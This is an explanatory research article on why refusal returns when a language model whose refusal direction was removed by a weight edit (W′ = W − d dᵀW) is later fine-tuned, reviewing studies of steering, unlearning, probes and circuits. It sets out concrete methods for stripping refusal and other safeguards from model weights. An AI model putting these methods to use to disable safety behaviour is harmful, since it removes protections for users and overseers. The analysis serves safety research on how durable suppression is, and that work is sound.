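# When fine-tuning restores a suppressed behaviour: reuse of existing circuits or construction of new ones

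## What can happen inside a model when a suppressed behaviour returns?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its computations. The result is a base model, which continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and declines some requests. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data.

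Developers and users sometimes want to rid a model of a behaviour, such as insulting people, showing knowledge of pathogens or refusing requests. Suppression is any change that stops a model from showing a behaviour it had. Recovery is the return of that behaviour after further training, including training that wasn't meant to restore it.

The example used throughout is a chat model that refuses harmful requests until someone edits its weights, after which it answers them. When someone else fine-tunes the edited model on ordinary example replies, it refuses again. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measured this sequence in five models. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6% after the edit, then rose to 61% after fine-tuning, even though the edit was still almost intact. They did not establish what produced the new refusals.

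### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers, and whatever one layer writes there stays unless a later layer cancels it.

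Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. In small models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete words split into several tokens. If "Ralph" appeared earlier as a single token and is later split into "R" and "alph", the head uses the earlier token to raise the probability of "alph" after "R".

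An MLP works on one position at a time. Its output is a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by how well the current input matches a paired pattern. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined these vectors in GPT-2 medium, which has 4,096 of them in each of its 24 layers. One vector promotes "garbage", "trash" and several swear words. Subtracting it from the residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

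Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer, and a direction is a vector in the space of these values that represents a concept or behaviour. Researchers can find a direction for refusal by running the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that, in a range of chat models, erasing this direction stops refusal and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

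A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces one for refusal, starting from about 261,000 candidate connections. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction from every layer lowered this to 6.3%, and restoring only the 3,000 highest-scoring connections to their normal values raised it to 95.3%. Disabling those connections in the normal model cut refusal to 20.3%, so they were enough to produce the behaviour, and most of it depended on them.

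### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained one on GPT-2's last layer to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and it correctly classified 94% of comments it had not seen. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from the open model OLMo-3. Refusals on the test set fell from 25% to zero, but a probe for moral content still scored 100%.

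Ablation removes a component or direction to see what depends on it. In a toy experiment from *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026), a two-layer transformer receives short strings with answers and has to infer whether the rule is to copy the first token or the last. In models trained mostly on copy-last at the start, replacing the output of the second layer's attention with its average value dropped copy-first accuracy to 2% and left copy-last at 99%. The same ablation damaged both tasks in models trained equally on both from the start, which shows that two models with the same behaviour can use different circuits.

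In activation patching, researchers copy an internal activation from one run or model into another and observe whether the behaviour follows. Bruijns and colleagues ran their model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted twin whose examples followed the other rule. They then repeated the corrupted run with a single activation copied in from the clean one, and scored the result as

(patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy),

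so that 1 means full restoration. In the models that had trained mostly on copy-last first, patching an input to the second layer's attention partly restored copy-last, the very task that had survived the loss of that attention block. Ablation alone would have suggested that the block had no part in the task. An ablation without effect may only mean that something else can supply the same signal.

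### Four ways to suppress a behaviour

A weight edit changes chosen matrices by formula, with no training. The one in the running example is embedded steering, which permanently removes, weakens or strengthens one direction in what the model writes to its activations. For a refusal direction d of length 1 and a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, full removal is

W′ = W − d dᵀW.

Multiplying by dᵀ gives dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix writes nothing along d for any input. Scaling the subtracted term by a factor below 1 weakens the signal instead of removing it. The edit leaves the matrices that read from the stream unchanged, so later layers can still respond to d if anything adds it to the stream.

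Further training suppresses a behaviour by rewarding something else, and it changes all the weights slightly. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, yet every set of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original (1 means the same direction, 0 means no shared direction). *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "wrapper" for a small, local learned change that leaves the underlying capability intact.

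Unlearning is also training, but it targets a particular body of knowledge. A common method raises the model's error on texts that contain the knowledge while holding its performance steady elsewhere. Glass and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, can restore unlearned knowledge without further training.

Pruning sets selected weights to zero or deletes whole neurons or heads. It removes only the parts that the person pruning has identified. Fine-tuning can restore these parts only if it is allowed to change the zeros. If the zeros stay fixed, any recovery has to rely on other parts of the model.

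### Reversal, reuse and rebuilding

In reversal, the behaviour returns because fine-tuning undoes the change that suppressed it. In the running example, the edited matrices would again write along the refusal direction in response to the same inputs as before. This is a natural first guess because training adjusts weights to reduce error, and if the new data contain refusals, restoring the old signal is one way to produce them.

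Reuse is recovery through circuits that were present before the suppression, and it takes two forms. In the first, the original circuit becomes active again while the edit is still in the weights. A partial edit would leave a weak refusal signal, and fine-tuning could strengthen the components that feed it or make later layers more sensitive to it. In the second, a different existing circuit produces the behaviour instead. Besides harmful requests, chat models decline requests that are too vague or beyond their abilities, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for such categories of refusal. A circuit that produced refusals of vague requests might come to produce refusals of harmful ones, but distinct directions do not establish that this happens.

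Rebuilding is recovery through a mechanism that did not exist before the fine-tuning. Researchers can try to force it, as with the method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a model to refuse while the refusal directions found so far are switched off. Each round therefore has to produce refusals that don't depend on those directions. This does not establish whether ordinary fine-tuning does something similar unintentionally.

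| Explanation | The suppressing change | What the new refusals depend on | What those parts did before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Gone | The original circuit | Refused harmful requests |
| Reuse of the original circuit | Still there | The original circuit | Refused harmful requests |
| Reuse of another circuit | Still there | Other existing components and connections | The same kind of work, on other prompts or as a spare |
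| Rebuilding | Still there | New connections or retrained components | Nothing equivalent |

A real case may not fit a single row, because refusal has stages that can be affected differently. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a rough sequence in which earlier layers compute whether a request calls for refusal and middle layers write the result to the residual stream. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) likewise places harm recognition and refusal execution in different layers. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal directions, with the first still active under some jailbreaks that suppress the second. An edited model might therefore keep its harm detection but lose the link to refusal. Fine-tuning could then reuse the existing detector and build a new link.

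The answer also depends on how closely one examines the circuit. When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned their toy models to refuse one of the two copying tasks, refusal used the components that had mattered most for copying, but those components produced a new output. A circuit consists of connections as well as components, so finding the same heads and MLPs in use is not enough to show that the circuit is old.

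Reversal and reuse can coincide. If the suppression was a wrapper and fine-tuning removes it, the suppressing change is reversed and the original circuit runs as before. The two differ only where the suppressing change survives, as it does in the running example.

### Pre-existing does not mean pre-trained

"The model already had it" can mean that a circuit existed before the suppression, or that the model learned it in pre-training. The difference is large for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's refusal direction with its nearest equivalent in the base model and got a cosine similarity of 0.155, against 0.070 for the upper range of matched random directions. The similarity hardly changed across 13 checkpoints late in pre-training, so the base model was not moving towards the later mechanism. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content had nearly settled by the end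 of pre-training. Post-training rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, and it then stayed stable.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, reaches a compatible result on a smaller related model, OLMo-2 1B, where the changes from training on the first token of refusals account for the refusal direction. Both results come only from OLMo models and concern directions rather than whole circuits. Base models do sometimes refuse, as the LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* reports. A commenter there points out that some base models are a poor guide to what raw web text teaches, because the pre-training data of Qwen2, for example, included instruction data and text from an earlier Qwen model. Refusal in chat models seems to be largely a product of post-training that builds on an ability to recognise harm learned in pre-training.

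The proper comparison for a recovered model is therefore the chat model just before the suppression, not the base model. Post-training was already over by then, so whatever it built was available for reuse, and recovering a refusal learned in post-training need not involve rebuilding it. Knowledge of harm from pre-training isn't enough to make the recovery a case of reuse either, because the route from harm to refusal may be new.

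### Why the answer matters

Suppose a developer suppresses a model's knowledge of pathogens and releases the weights. If fine-tuning brings the knowledge back through a circuit that was there all along, the suppression only hid it. If fine-tuning has to build a new circuit, the suppression may have actually removed knowledge, though leftover parts could still let the new circuit form with little training.

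The explanations also call for different checks. Reversal would be visible when comparing the edited matrices before and after training. Under reuse, that comparison can show no sign of reversal even though the behaviour returns, but the circuit is already in the suppressed model, so probes and patching might find it before release. Under rebuilding, there is no finished circuit to find in advance, so any warning has to come from the training data or from monitoring the model as it trains. Testing the behaviour after each round of training works in every case, but it detects the behaviour only after it has returned.

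## Does fine-tuning bring a steered behaviour back by undoing the weight edit?

Reversal is the easiest explanation to check because it only requires comparing weights. Glass and colleagues did this for twenty training runs and found that fine-tuning undid less than 1% of the edit in every run, including those where the behaviour came back almost completely. This rules out simple reversal, but it does little to show whether fine-tuning reuses existing circuits or builds new ones.

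### From steering activations to editing weights

Steering usually means changing a model's activations while it runs. To remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh).

Here dᵀh is a single number, the amount of d in h. What a layer adds to the residual stream has the form h = Wz, where z holds the layer's internal activations and W is its output matrix. Substituting this gives

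h′ = Wz − d dᵀWz = (W − d dᵀW)z.

Replacing W once with W′ = W − d dᵀW therefore has the same effect as correcting every activation, with no extra computation when the model runs. This works only because the correction is proportional to the layer's output. Another common form of steering adds a fixed vector that doesn't depend on z, so a change to W can't reproduce it.

Glass and colleagues applied the full removal to the refusal direction in three Llama models. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B they removed it only partly, multiplying the subtracted term by a strength a that varied between layers. In a separate set of edits to all five models they strengthened a direction for brief answers by reversing the sign:

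W′ = W + a d dᵀW.

This suppresses long answers instead of refusals, and recovery means that the answers get longer again.

### What happened to the refusals

Each edited model then went through one of two kinds of further training, both of which could change all its weights. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. The examples were 262,144 items from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions with answers. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals, so the training data contained roughly 260, or about one for every four batches of 256 examples. They wanted some refusals in the data because training unrelated to refusal would put no pressure on the edit.

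The other kind was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes replies to a set of prompts, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompts came from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset.

To measure refusal, Glass and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful prompts and had another language model label the replies. A warning followed by a full answer counted as compliance. A simple keyword check agreed with these labels on 92.4% of 3,000 replies. They then calculated preservation, the share of the edit's effect that survives training:

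P = (R_before − R_trained) / (R_before − R_edited),

where R is the refusal rate. A P of 1 means that the edit is as effective as ever, and 0 means that refusals are back at their original rate. For Llama-3.1-8B after SFT,

P = (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47,

so the edit lost slightly more than half its effect.

| Model | Before edit | After edit | Edit, then SFT | P after SFT | Edit, then RLHF | SFT without edit |
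|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 7% | 94% |

On average, SFT removed 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF removed 2%. The recovery under SFT is much too large to be a sampling error. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the refusal rate is 0% to 3% after the edit and 41% to 61% after SFT. It is less clear how much the recovery would vary if the training were repeated. Glass and colleagues repeated only RLHF on Qwen3-14B, a condition in which almost none of the refusal came back, and the refusal rate stayed between 13% and 16% in all five runs.

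The last column of the table is their control. They put the unedited models through the same SFT, saw little change in refusal, and concluded that the recovery comes from reversing the edit's effect, not from SFT making any model refuse more. The control is weaker than it looks because four of the five models already refused at least 96% of the prompts, which left SFT almost no room to raise the rate. SOLAR was the only model with room, and its rate rose from 60% to 79%. These data may therefore teach refusal to any model that doesn't already refuse.

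The control also suggests that some of the edit's effect on SOLAR survived SFT. After SFT, SOLAR reaches 79% without the edit and 62% with it. Using 79% as the baseline, P would be (0.79 − 0.62) / (0.79 − 0.04) = 0.23, rather than the original −0.04, which suggests that SFT removed the effect entirely.

### What happened to the short answers

On 300 prompts that asked for explanations and told the model to be brief, the brevity edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The average was 68.6 tokens after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF. After SFT, the three Llama models kept at least the full effect, with P between 1.00 and 1.22, but P was only 0.29 for Qwen3-14B and −0.03 for SOLAR.

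Qwen3-14B's low value is partly an artefact of its short answers. They were only 31 tokens long before the edit, so a change of ten tokens changes P a lot. Short answers don't explain SOLAR's result, since its answers went from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 and then back to 128.2.

In the RLHF control, unedited models given the same training produced answers of 95.9 tokens, so the edited models' shorter answers come mostly from the edit. Glass and colleagues report no such control for SFT, so the values above 1 in two Llama models might mean only that SFT itself shortens answers.

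Glass and colleagues explain the overall pattern by what the training rewards. OpenOrca contains refusals, which directly counteract the refusal edit, but few examples that contradict brevity. The averages fit this explanation, but SOLAR doesn't fit it well, because its brevity disappeared without any obvious training pressure. They also used a single SFT dataset and didn't vary the share of refusals in it, so the link between pressure and recovery is plausible but rests on a few comparisons.

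Qwen3-14B and SOLAR, the two models with partial refusal edits, recovered the most refusal. This may have more to do with the models than with the edits, because the same two models also lost the most brevity, even though all five had received the same kind of brevity edit. The refusal result is therefore not clear evidence of reuse, in which SFT would amplify the signal left by the partial edits.

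### Why the SFT and RLHF results are not comparable

Glass and colleagues make no formal comparison between RLHF and SFT, and they warn against concluding that RLHF is gentler on embedded steering, because the two kinds of training differed in almost everything. The datasets were different, SFT ran for 1,024 steps and RLHF for about 420, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was ten times higher in SFT.

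The training signal also differed. SFT gave the model about 260 refusals to copy. RLHF can only reinforce replies that the model itself writes, and the edited models hardly ever refused. Each RLHF run used about 107,500 prompts. If 0.1% of them called for a refusal and the model refused 6% of those, the whole run would have produced about six refusals to reinforce. This is a rough estimate, and low scores for harmful answers also push a model away from giving them. But it suggests why refusal might fail to return under RLHF even if its circuit were still there.

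RLHF also changed the weights less than SFT did. Going by the averages that Glass and colleagues report, SFT altered the weights along a random direction by about 0.8% and RLHF by about 0.2%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a gap: reinforcement learning, including methods other than RLHF, left between 68.5% and 96% of a model's parameters unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. *GRRR* (2026) finds that in models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, the weight change from reinforcement learning was 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the combined change. The refusal edit may have kept its effect under RLHF simply because the model received less training. A fair test would use the same prompts for both methods and match the total change in the weights.

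### How much of the edit came back

The weight comparison covers the matrices through which attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream. For each matrix, let W_orig be its value in the original model, W_edit its value after the edit, and W_ft its value after fine-tuning. The edit is E = W_edit − W_orig, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by U = W_ft − W_edit.

The product dᵀW is a row of numbers, one for each input to the matrix, which determines how much each input adds to the output along d. Its length, written ‖dᵀW‖, indicates how strongly the matrix can write to d. The recovery ratio measures how much of this length has returned:

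ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖).

At 0 the row is as long as the edit left it, and at 1 it has its original length. But a row can regain its length with entirely different numbers in it, so Glass and colleagues also calculate a reversal fraction:

rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖².

The term ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in U and E. If fine-tuning exactly cancels the edit, U = −E and rev = 1. If the fine-tuning change is orthogonal to the edit, ⟨U, E⟩ = 0 and rev = 0.

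Both quantities could be small because fine-tuning left d alone. To check, they measure the relative update along any direction v,

u(v) = ‖vᵀU‖ / ‖vᵀW_orig‖,

and compare u(d) with the average for 1,000 random directions.

| Condition | Behaviour recovered (1 − P) | ρ | rev | u(d) | u(d) relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, then SFT | 69% | 1.02% | 0.27% | 2.13% | 2.52 times |
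| Refusal removed, then RLHF | 2% | 0.53% | 0.04% | 0.71% | 4.06 times |
| Brevity strengthened, then SFT | 27% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1.35% | 1.65 times |
| Brevity strengthened, then RLHF | −3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.65% | 3.45 times |

Over all twenty runs, ρ averages 0.004 and never reaches 0.02. The reversal fraction averages 0.09%. Its highest value, 0.79%, occurred in SOLAR after refusal removal and SFT, the run with the greatest behavioural recovery. Fine-tuning did change the weights along d, by 1.21% on average, compared with 0.55% along random directions. The ratio of these two changes, calculated for each run, averages 2.9.

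Relative to random directions, that extra activity along d was greater under RLHF, where refusal stayed suppressed, than under SFT, where refusal returned. The activity is therefore not a sign that training was counteracting the edit.

Glass and colleagues also compare behavioural recovery with ρ across the twenty runs. They find a correlation of 0.23 (p = 0.32) and take the two to be largely independent. Twenty runs are too few to establish that, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.61, which includes fairly strong correlations. The sizes of the recovery and of ρ are better evidence. For example, SOLAR's long answers returned in full, although ρ was at most 0.1% in every run that combined the brevity edit with SFT.

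### What the angle of the update explains

Glass and colleagues conclude that ρ is small because the fine-tuning update points in the wrong direction, not because it is missing. In the six runs with full removal, they calculated the cosine between dᵀU, the row that fine-tuning added, and dᵀW_orig, the row that the edit had deleted. The average was 0.071, so the two rows are almost at right angles.

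For those six runs the algebra doesn't support this. Full removal makes dᵀW_edit zero, and since W_ft = W_edit + U, it follows that dᵀW_ft = dᵀU. The recovery ratio of each matrix becomes

ρ = (‖dᵀU‖ − 0) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − 0) = u(d).

This expression doesn't include an angle, so ρ would be the same if the new row pointed exactly along the old one. ρ is small because fine-tuning changed the weights along d by only a small fraction of their original size.

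The angle does affect the reversal fraction. With full removal E = −d dᵀW_orig, which gives

rev = ⟨dᵀU, dᵀW_orig⟩ / ‖dᵀW_orig‖² = u(d) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the rows. An update of 2% with a cosine of 0.071 undoes 0.14% of the edit. With a cosine of 1 it would still undo only 2%. So the near-right angle explains why fine-tuning undid a tenth of a percent and not 2%, but the size of the update already explains why the remaining 98% of the edit stayed in place.

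The explanation works better for the other fourteen runs, where the edit weakened or strengthened d without deleting it. In those runs the edit leaves a long row, and adding a short row at right angles to it barely changes its length. To a first approximation, ρ is u(d) cos θ / a, apart from the sign. The difference shows in the table above, where u(d) is more than thirty times as large as ρ in the brevity runs with SFT but only about twice as large in the refusal runs with SFT. However, the reported cosine comes from the six runs where the angle has no influence on ρ.

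The update along d is nearly at a right angle to the axis that would undo the edit. The cosine is 0.071, so the part of the update along the old row has 7.1% of the update's length. Perpendicular parts combine by their squares, so this part makes up 0.5% of the squared length, and the other 99.5% lies elsewhere. Glass and colleagues say that about 93% of the update points away from the axis, which understates how close it is to a right angle.

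The average cosine of 0.071 is still larger than chance would typically give. Two random rows of 4,096 numbers, the width of the attention output matrices in the 8B Llama models, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. The difference suggests that fine-tuning moved slightly towards the old row, although Glass and colleagues give no random baseline for the average.

A low cosine is also unsurprising given how training works. In basic gradient descent, each example changes the row along d by a multiple of that example's input activations z, so the new row is a weighted sum of activations from the fine-tuning data. Pre-training and post-training had shaped the old row on far more text, for every purpose it served. Fine-tuning could restore much of the old row's effect on refusal without reproducing the row.

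### An intact edit was the expected result

Fine-tuning in these runs changed the weights by 0.55% on average along a random direction, while restoring a deleted row takes a change of 100%, about 180 times as much. Training can in principle concentrate its changes in one direction, and it did so mildly here, but nothing suggests that it would do so a hundredfold.

We would therefore expect the edit to remain nearly intact whether the refusals came from an old circuit or a new one. Finding it nearly intact is evidence against fine-tuning having reversed the edit, but it doesn't help distinguish reuse from rebuilding.

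Such small changes can still transform a model's behaviour, because a reply may depend on a few tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics in *Sparse but Critical*. The training substantially changed the models' predictions at only a small share of token positions. By swapping tokens between the trained and untrained models, they showed that the gains in accuracy depended on those positions. A refusal is probably an even clearer case, since the first few words largely determine whether the model declines.

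An edit can also lose its effect when fine-tuning leaves the edited weights unchanged. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) wrote new facts into the weights of Llama 2 and then fine-tuned only the layers that held none of the edits. The edits' success rate still fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edited facts, and from 100% to 60% with 1,000. The unedited model scores 20% on this measure. Success rates were higher after fine-tuning all the layers, at 98% and 91%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to each layer changing more when fewer layers are trained.

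An edit may stop working without the old mechanism coming back, so the word "recovery" can be misleading. In one of their examples, an edit changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. The same could happen with refusals, where a new way of declining would look much like the old one if we measured only the refusal rate. The comparison is limited because these edits inserted facts, while the refusal edit removed a signal.

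### The removed direction may still carry the refusals

Glass and colleagues infer from the weight measurements that the recovery has to come from "other pathways", and they expect that the original direction no longer controls the recovered refusals. Neither claim follows from the small values of ρ and rev, because an update at right angles to the old row still writes to d, but in response to a different mixture of inputs.

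The strength of the refusal signal depends on how well the row matches the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so a short row that matches well can produce a stronger signal than a long one that matches badly.

Suppose the old row has length 1, and the inputs for harmful prompts differ from those for harmless ones by a vector s, also of length 1. If the cosine between s and the old row is 0.07, the original matrix separated the two kinds of prompt by 0.07 along d, and full removal reduced this to zero. If fine-tuning then adds a row of length 0.02 exactly along s, the separation becomes 0.02, which is 29% of what the edit removed. But ρ is 2%, the cosine between the new row and the old one is 0.07, and rev is 0.14%. These values are close to those Glass and colleagues measured in the fully edited models.

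The example shows that a substantial refusal signal could return along the original direction while the edit looks almost unchanged. It assumes a perfect match with s, which is the most favourable case, and nobody has shown that anything close to this happened.

Later layers could then compensate by responding more strongly to d. The weight measurements would miss this because they leave out the matrices through which layers read from the residual stream. They also leave out the token embedding, the matrix that turns each token into its first vector, which such edits typically change too. With a partial edit, even the writing matrices could stay unchanged, since larger inputs from earlier layers would be enough to strengthen the remaining signal. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that rev detects only a direct, linear undoing of the edit, not one that arises from several changes acting together.

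In such a case, the recovery would be partly reuse and partly rebuilding, because newly trained weights would write the signal and old layers would read it.

### What nobody has tested

Glass and colleagues describe the recovery in different ways. In their introduction, they suggest a model that has already learned to refuse might route signals through existing circuits. In their discussion, they write that the model appears to "develop other mechanisms", and the abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, describes fine-tuning as developing "alternate pathways". Both phrases sound more like building new circuits than reusing old ones. Glass and colleagues are most exact in their limitations section, where they say they did not trace the recovered mechanism and can't tell whether it is old or new. Nobody appears to have published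 a reply or a replication.

The easiest experiment still to be run is to apply the same edit again after fine-tuning has restored the refusals. If the refusals disappear, they still depended on d. If they persist, as Glass and colleagues predict, they don't depend on d. Persistence still wouldn't show whether fine-tuning had reused an existing circuit or built a new one, because chat models have several refusal directions and the recovered refusals might depend on one of the others.

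It would also help to measure how far harmful and harmless prompts differ along d at each layer of the original, edited and recovered models. If the difference is small in the early layers of the recovered model and grows in later ones, the later layers are amplifying the small difference that fine-tuning restored. This measurement needs only activations, with no further training.

A full answer requires comparing the circuit in the original model with the circuit in the recovered one. The tools for tracing these circuits exist. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used activation patching to trace the circuits through which steering changes refusal.

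The study also lacks a never-learned control, a comparable model that never refused and receives the same SFT. If that model came to refuse about as often as the edited ones, the 260 refusals in OpenOrca would be enough to explain the result, without assuming that anything survived the edit. If it refused much less, something left in the edited models must have helped, though this could be an ability to recognise harm rather than a complete refusal circuit. A further run on OpenOrca with every refusal removed would show whether the behaviour returns when the training data contain no examples of it.

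## What does suppression leave intact inside the model?

Fine-tuning can reuse a circuit only if the circuit survived the suppression. Several experiments show that circuits can survive, sometimes well enough that the behaviour returns without retraining. Most of this evidence comes from small models and mild suppression, and in some of the same experiments harsher training did lasting damage.

### Counting letters with a shortcut

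The view that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper over a model's existing abilities comes from Jain and colleagues. This is hard to test in a large language model because nobody knows exactly what the model could do before fine-tuning, so they used small transformers whose abilities they controlled.

They built some of these models with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program directly into transformer weights. The main program counted how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. Other models, with six layers and about 3 million parameters, learned to count by training on random strings generated from a formal grammar. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting *a* in the last 40 positions.

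Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count *b* instead, and they planted a shortcut. In a chosen share of the strings, the number of *b*s exceeded the number of *a*s by a fixed amount, which was one in the trained models. In those strings, a model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one. This is the simplest form of wrapper. The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability to count *a* and g adds one.

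Whether a model relied on the shortcut depended on its pre-training. When only 0.1% of the pre-training counting questions were about *b*, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that contained the shortcut. When 30% were about *b*, it learned to count *b* properly even if most of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call an ability from pre-training weakly relevant if it solves only the fine-tuning examples and strongly relevant if it solves the new task in general.

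### Looking for the old ability

After fine-tuning, many of the models could no longer count *a* when asked to. Jain and colleagues used four methods to find out what had happened to that ability.

The first method was pruning. They scored each neuron by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the error on the old task, which estimates how much that error would fall if the neuron were removed, and then deleted the highest-scoring neurons. In weakly relevant cases with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*, while the ability to count *b* declined. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on *a* by more than 60%, but only if the fine-tuning strings had contained the shortcut.

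Linear probes on each layer could still read the number of *a*s in most of the fine-tuned models, about as well as in the original. Accuracy dropped only when the learning rate was higher and the ability was weakly relevant. In the compiled models, attention maps, which show the tokens that each attention head draws on, followed a similar pattern. Attention stayed on *a* at a low learning rate, and spread to *b* only when the rate was higher and the shortcut was absent.

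The fourth method was reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on the old task again and counted the steps until it succeeded. The control model, which had learned to count *b* but never *a*, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Models with a strongly relevant ability needed 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one needed about 3,000. This faster relearning could come from either a complete circuit or leftover parts.

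The weakly relevant case also shows that slow retraining doesn't mean the circuit is gone. Deleting a few neurons brought the ability back immediately, so most of the circuit must still have been in place, yet gradient descent took thousands of steps to restore it.

These models had learned a new task that happened to displace the old one. Jain and colleagues also imitated deliberate suppression by training a model to answer with the number of *b*s when asked for the number of *a*s. The old ability returned about as quickly as in the other models, and probes could still read the correct count.

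The wrapper account does not hold at every learning rate. When researchers fine-tuned a compiled model at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, gentle reverse fine-tuning no longer restored the old ability. They concluded that the higher rate had damaged the circuit itself.

### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the work on 91-million-parameter language models trained on synthetic children's stories. Each story came with an instruction that could ask for features such as a twist or foreshadowing. They tried to suppress twists in three ways. Filtering removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data. Randomisation did the same, but also attached the twist instruction to stories without twists so that the model would learn to ignore it. Mix and match filtered the data and replaced the foreshadowing instruction with the twist instruction.

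They then retrained every model on stories with twists, including the never-learned control, which had seen no such stories in pre-training. The table shows the share of generated stories that a classifier labelled as having a twist.

| Suppression method | Learning rate | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
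| Randomisation | Higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match | Higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | Lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation | Lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match | Lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Never-learned control | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering hardly counts as deletion, since the filtered models still wrote twists in 44% and 69% of their stories before any retraining. This is unsurprising because filtering gives a model no examples that contradict the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues say most of the scores fall close to zero, which doesn't fit these figures.

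The randomised models allow a fairer comparison because they started at 12%, the same as the control. The classifier is right 92% of the time, so a rate of 12% may mean there were almost no real twists. The randomised models were ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, but not after 3,000.

Nearly every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests each may be based on as few as 16 stories. A difference between 56% and 31% would then be nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The models' prediction error on stories with twists is better evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

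### The trouble with probes

Jain and colleagues define an ability as something that a linear probe can recover from one of the model's layers. By this definition, a successful probe shows that the ability is present, even if the model no longer uses the information the probe recovers.

High probe accuracy may not even mean that the information is in the model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to separate politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones in nine open-weight models, and the probes scored 100% in every layer tested. When Frank shuffled the labels in one model, the probes still scored 100% in nearly all layers. With only 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can fit any division of the data.

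The remedy is to test the probe on a kind of prompt it was not trained on. Frank did this by holding out one political topic at a time, and the probe at each model's best layer scored between 94% and 100%. In a similar test on held-out prompts, shuffled labels gave about 50%, which is chance. Frank notes that Hewitt and Liang proposed comparable control tasks in 2019.

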